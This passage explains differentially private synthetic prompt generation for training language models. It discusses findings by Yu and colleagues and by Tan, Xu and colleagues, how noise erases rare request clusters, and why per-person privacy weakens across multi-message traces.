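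Yu and colleagues report that models trained on the synthetic prompts performed comparably to models trained on the real ones, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But an average can hide losses among rare requests, which are one of the main reasons for wanting real logs. If the noise typically changes each count in step 3 by about 10, a cluster with 5,000 real prompts is hardly affected, but one with 3 may disappear or quadruple. The guarantee makes some loss of this kind unavoidable, because the method must not reveal a request that only one person makes.

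Later work has reduced the computation this approach needs. In *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a generator with only 140 million parameters, first trained on public text. The generator then learns the wording of the private data under differential privacy, while a noisy count of topics determines how often to sample each kind of text.

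Extending the guarantee from prompts to whole traces is harder. If it protects each message with a given ε, the guarantee for a person who contributed 20 messages weakens to 20ε, which for ε = 1 is almost no protection. Protecting everything a person wrote as one record solves this, but requires more noise for the same ε. Synthetic first prompts can replace the customer prompts in InstructGPT's last training stage, but they contain no reactions, so they can't replace the complaints, kept edits and changes of plan that later methods learn from.
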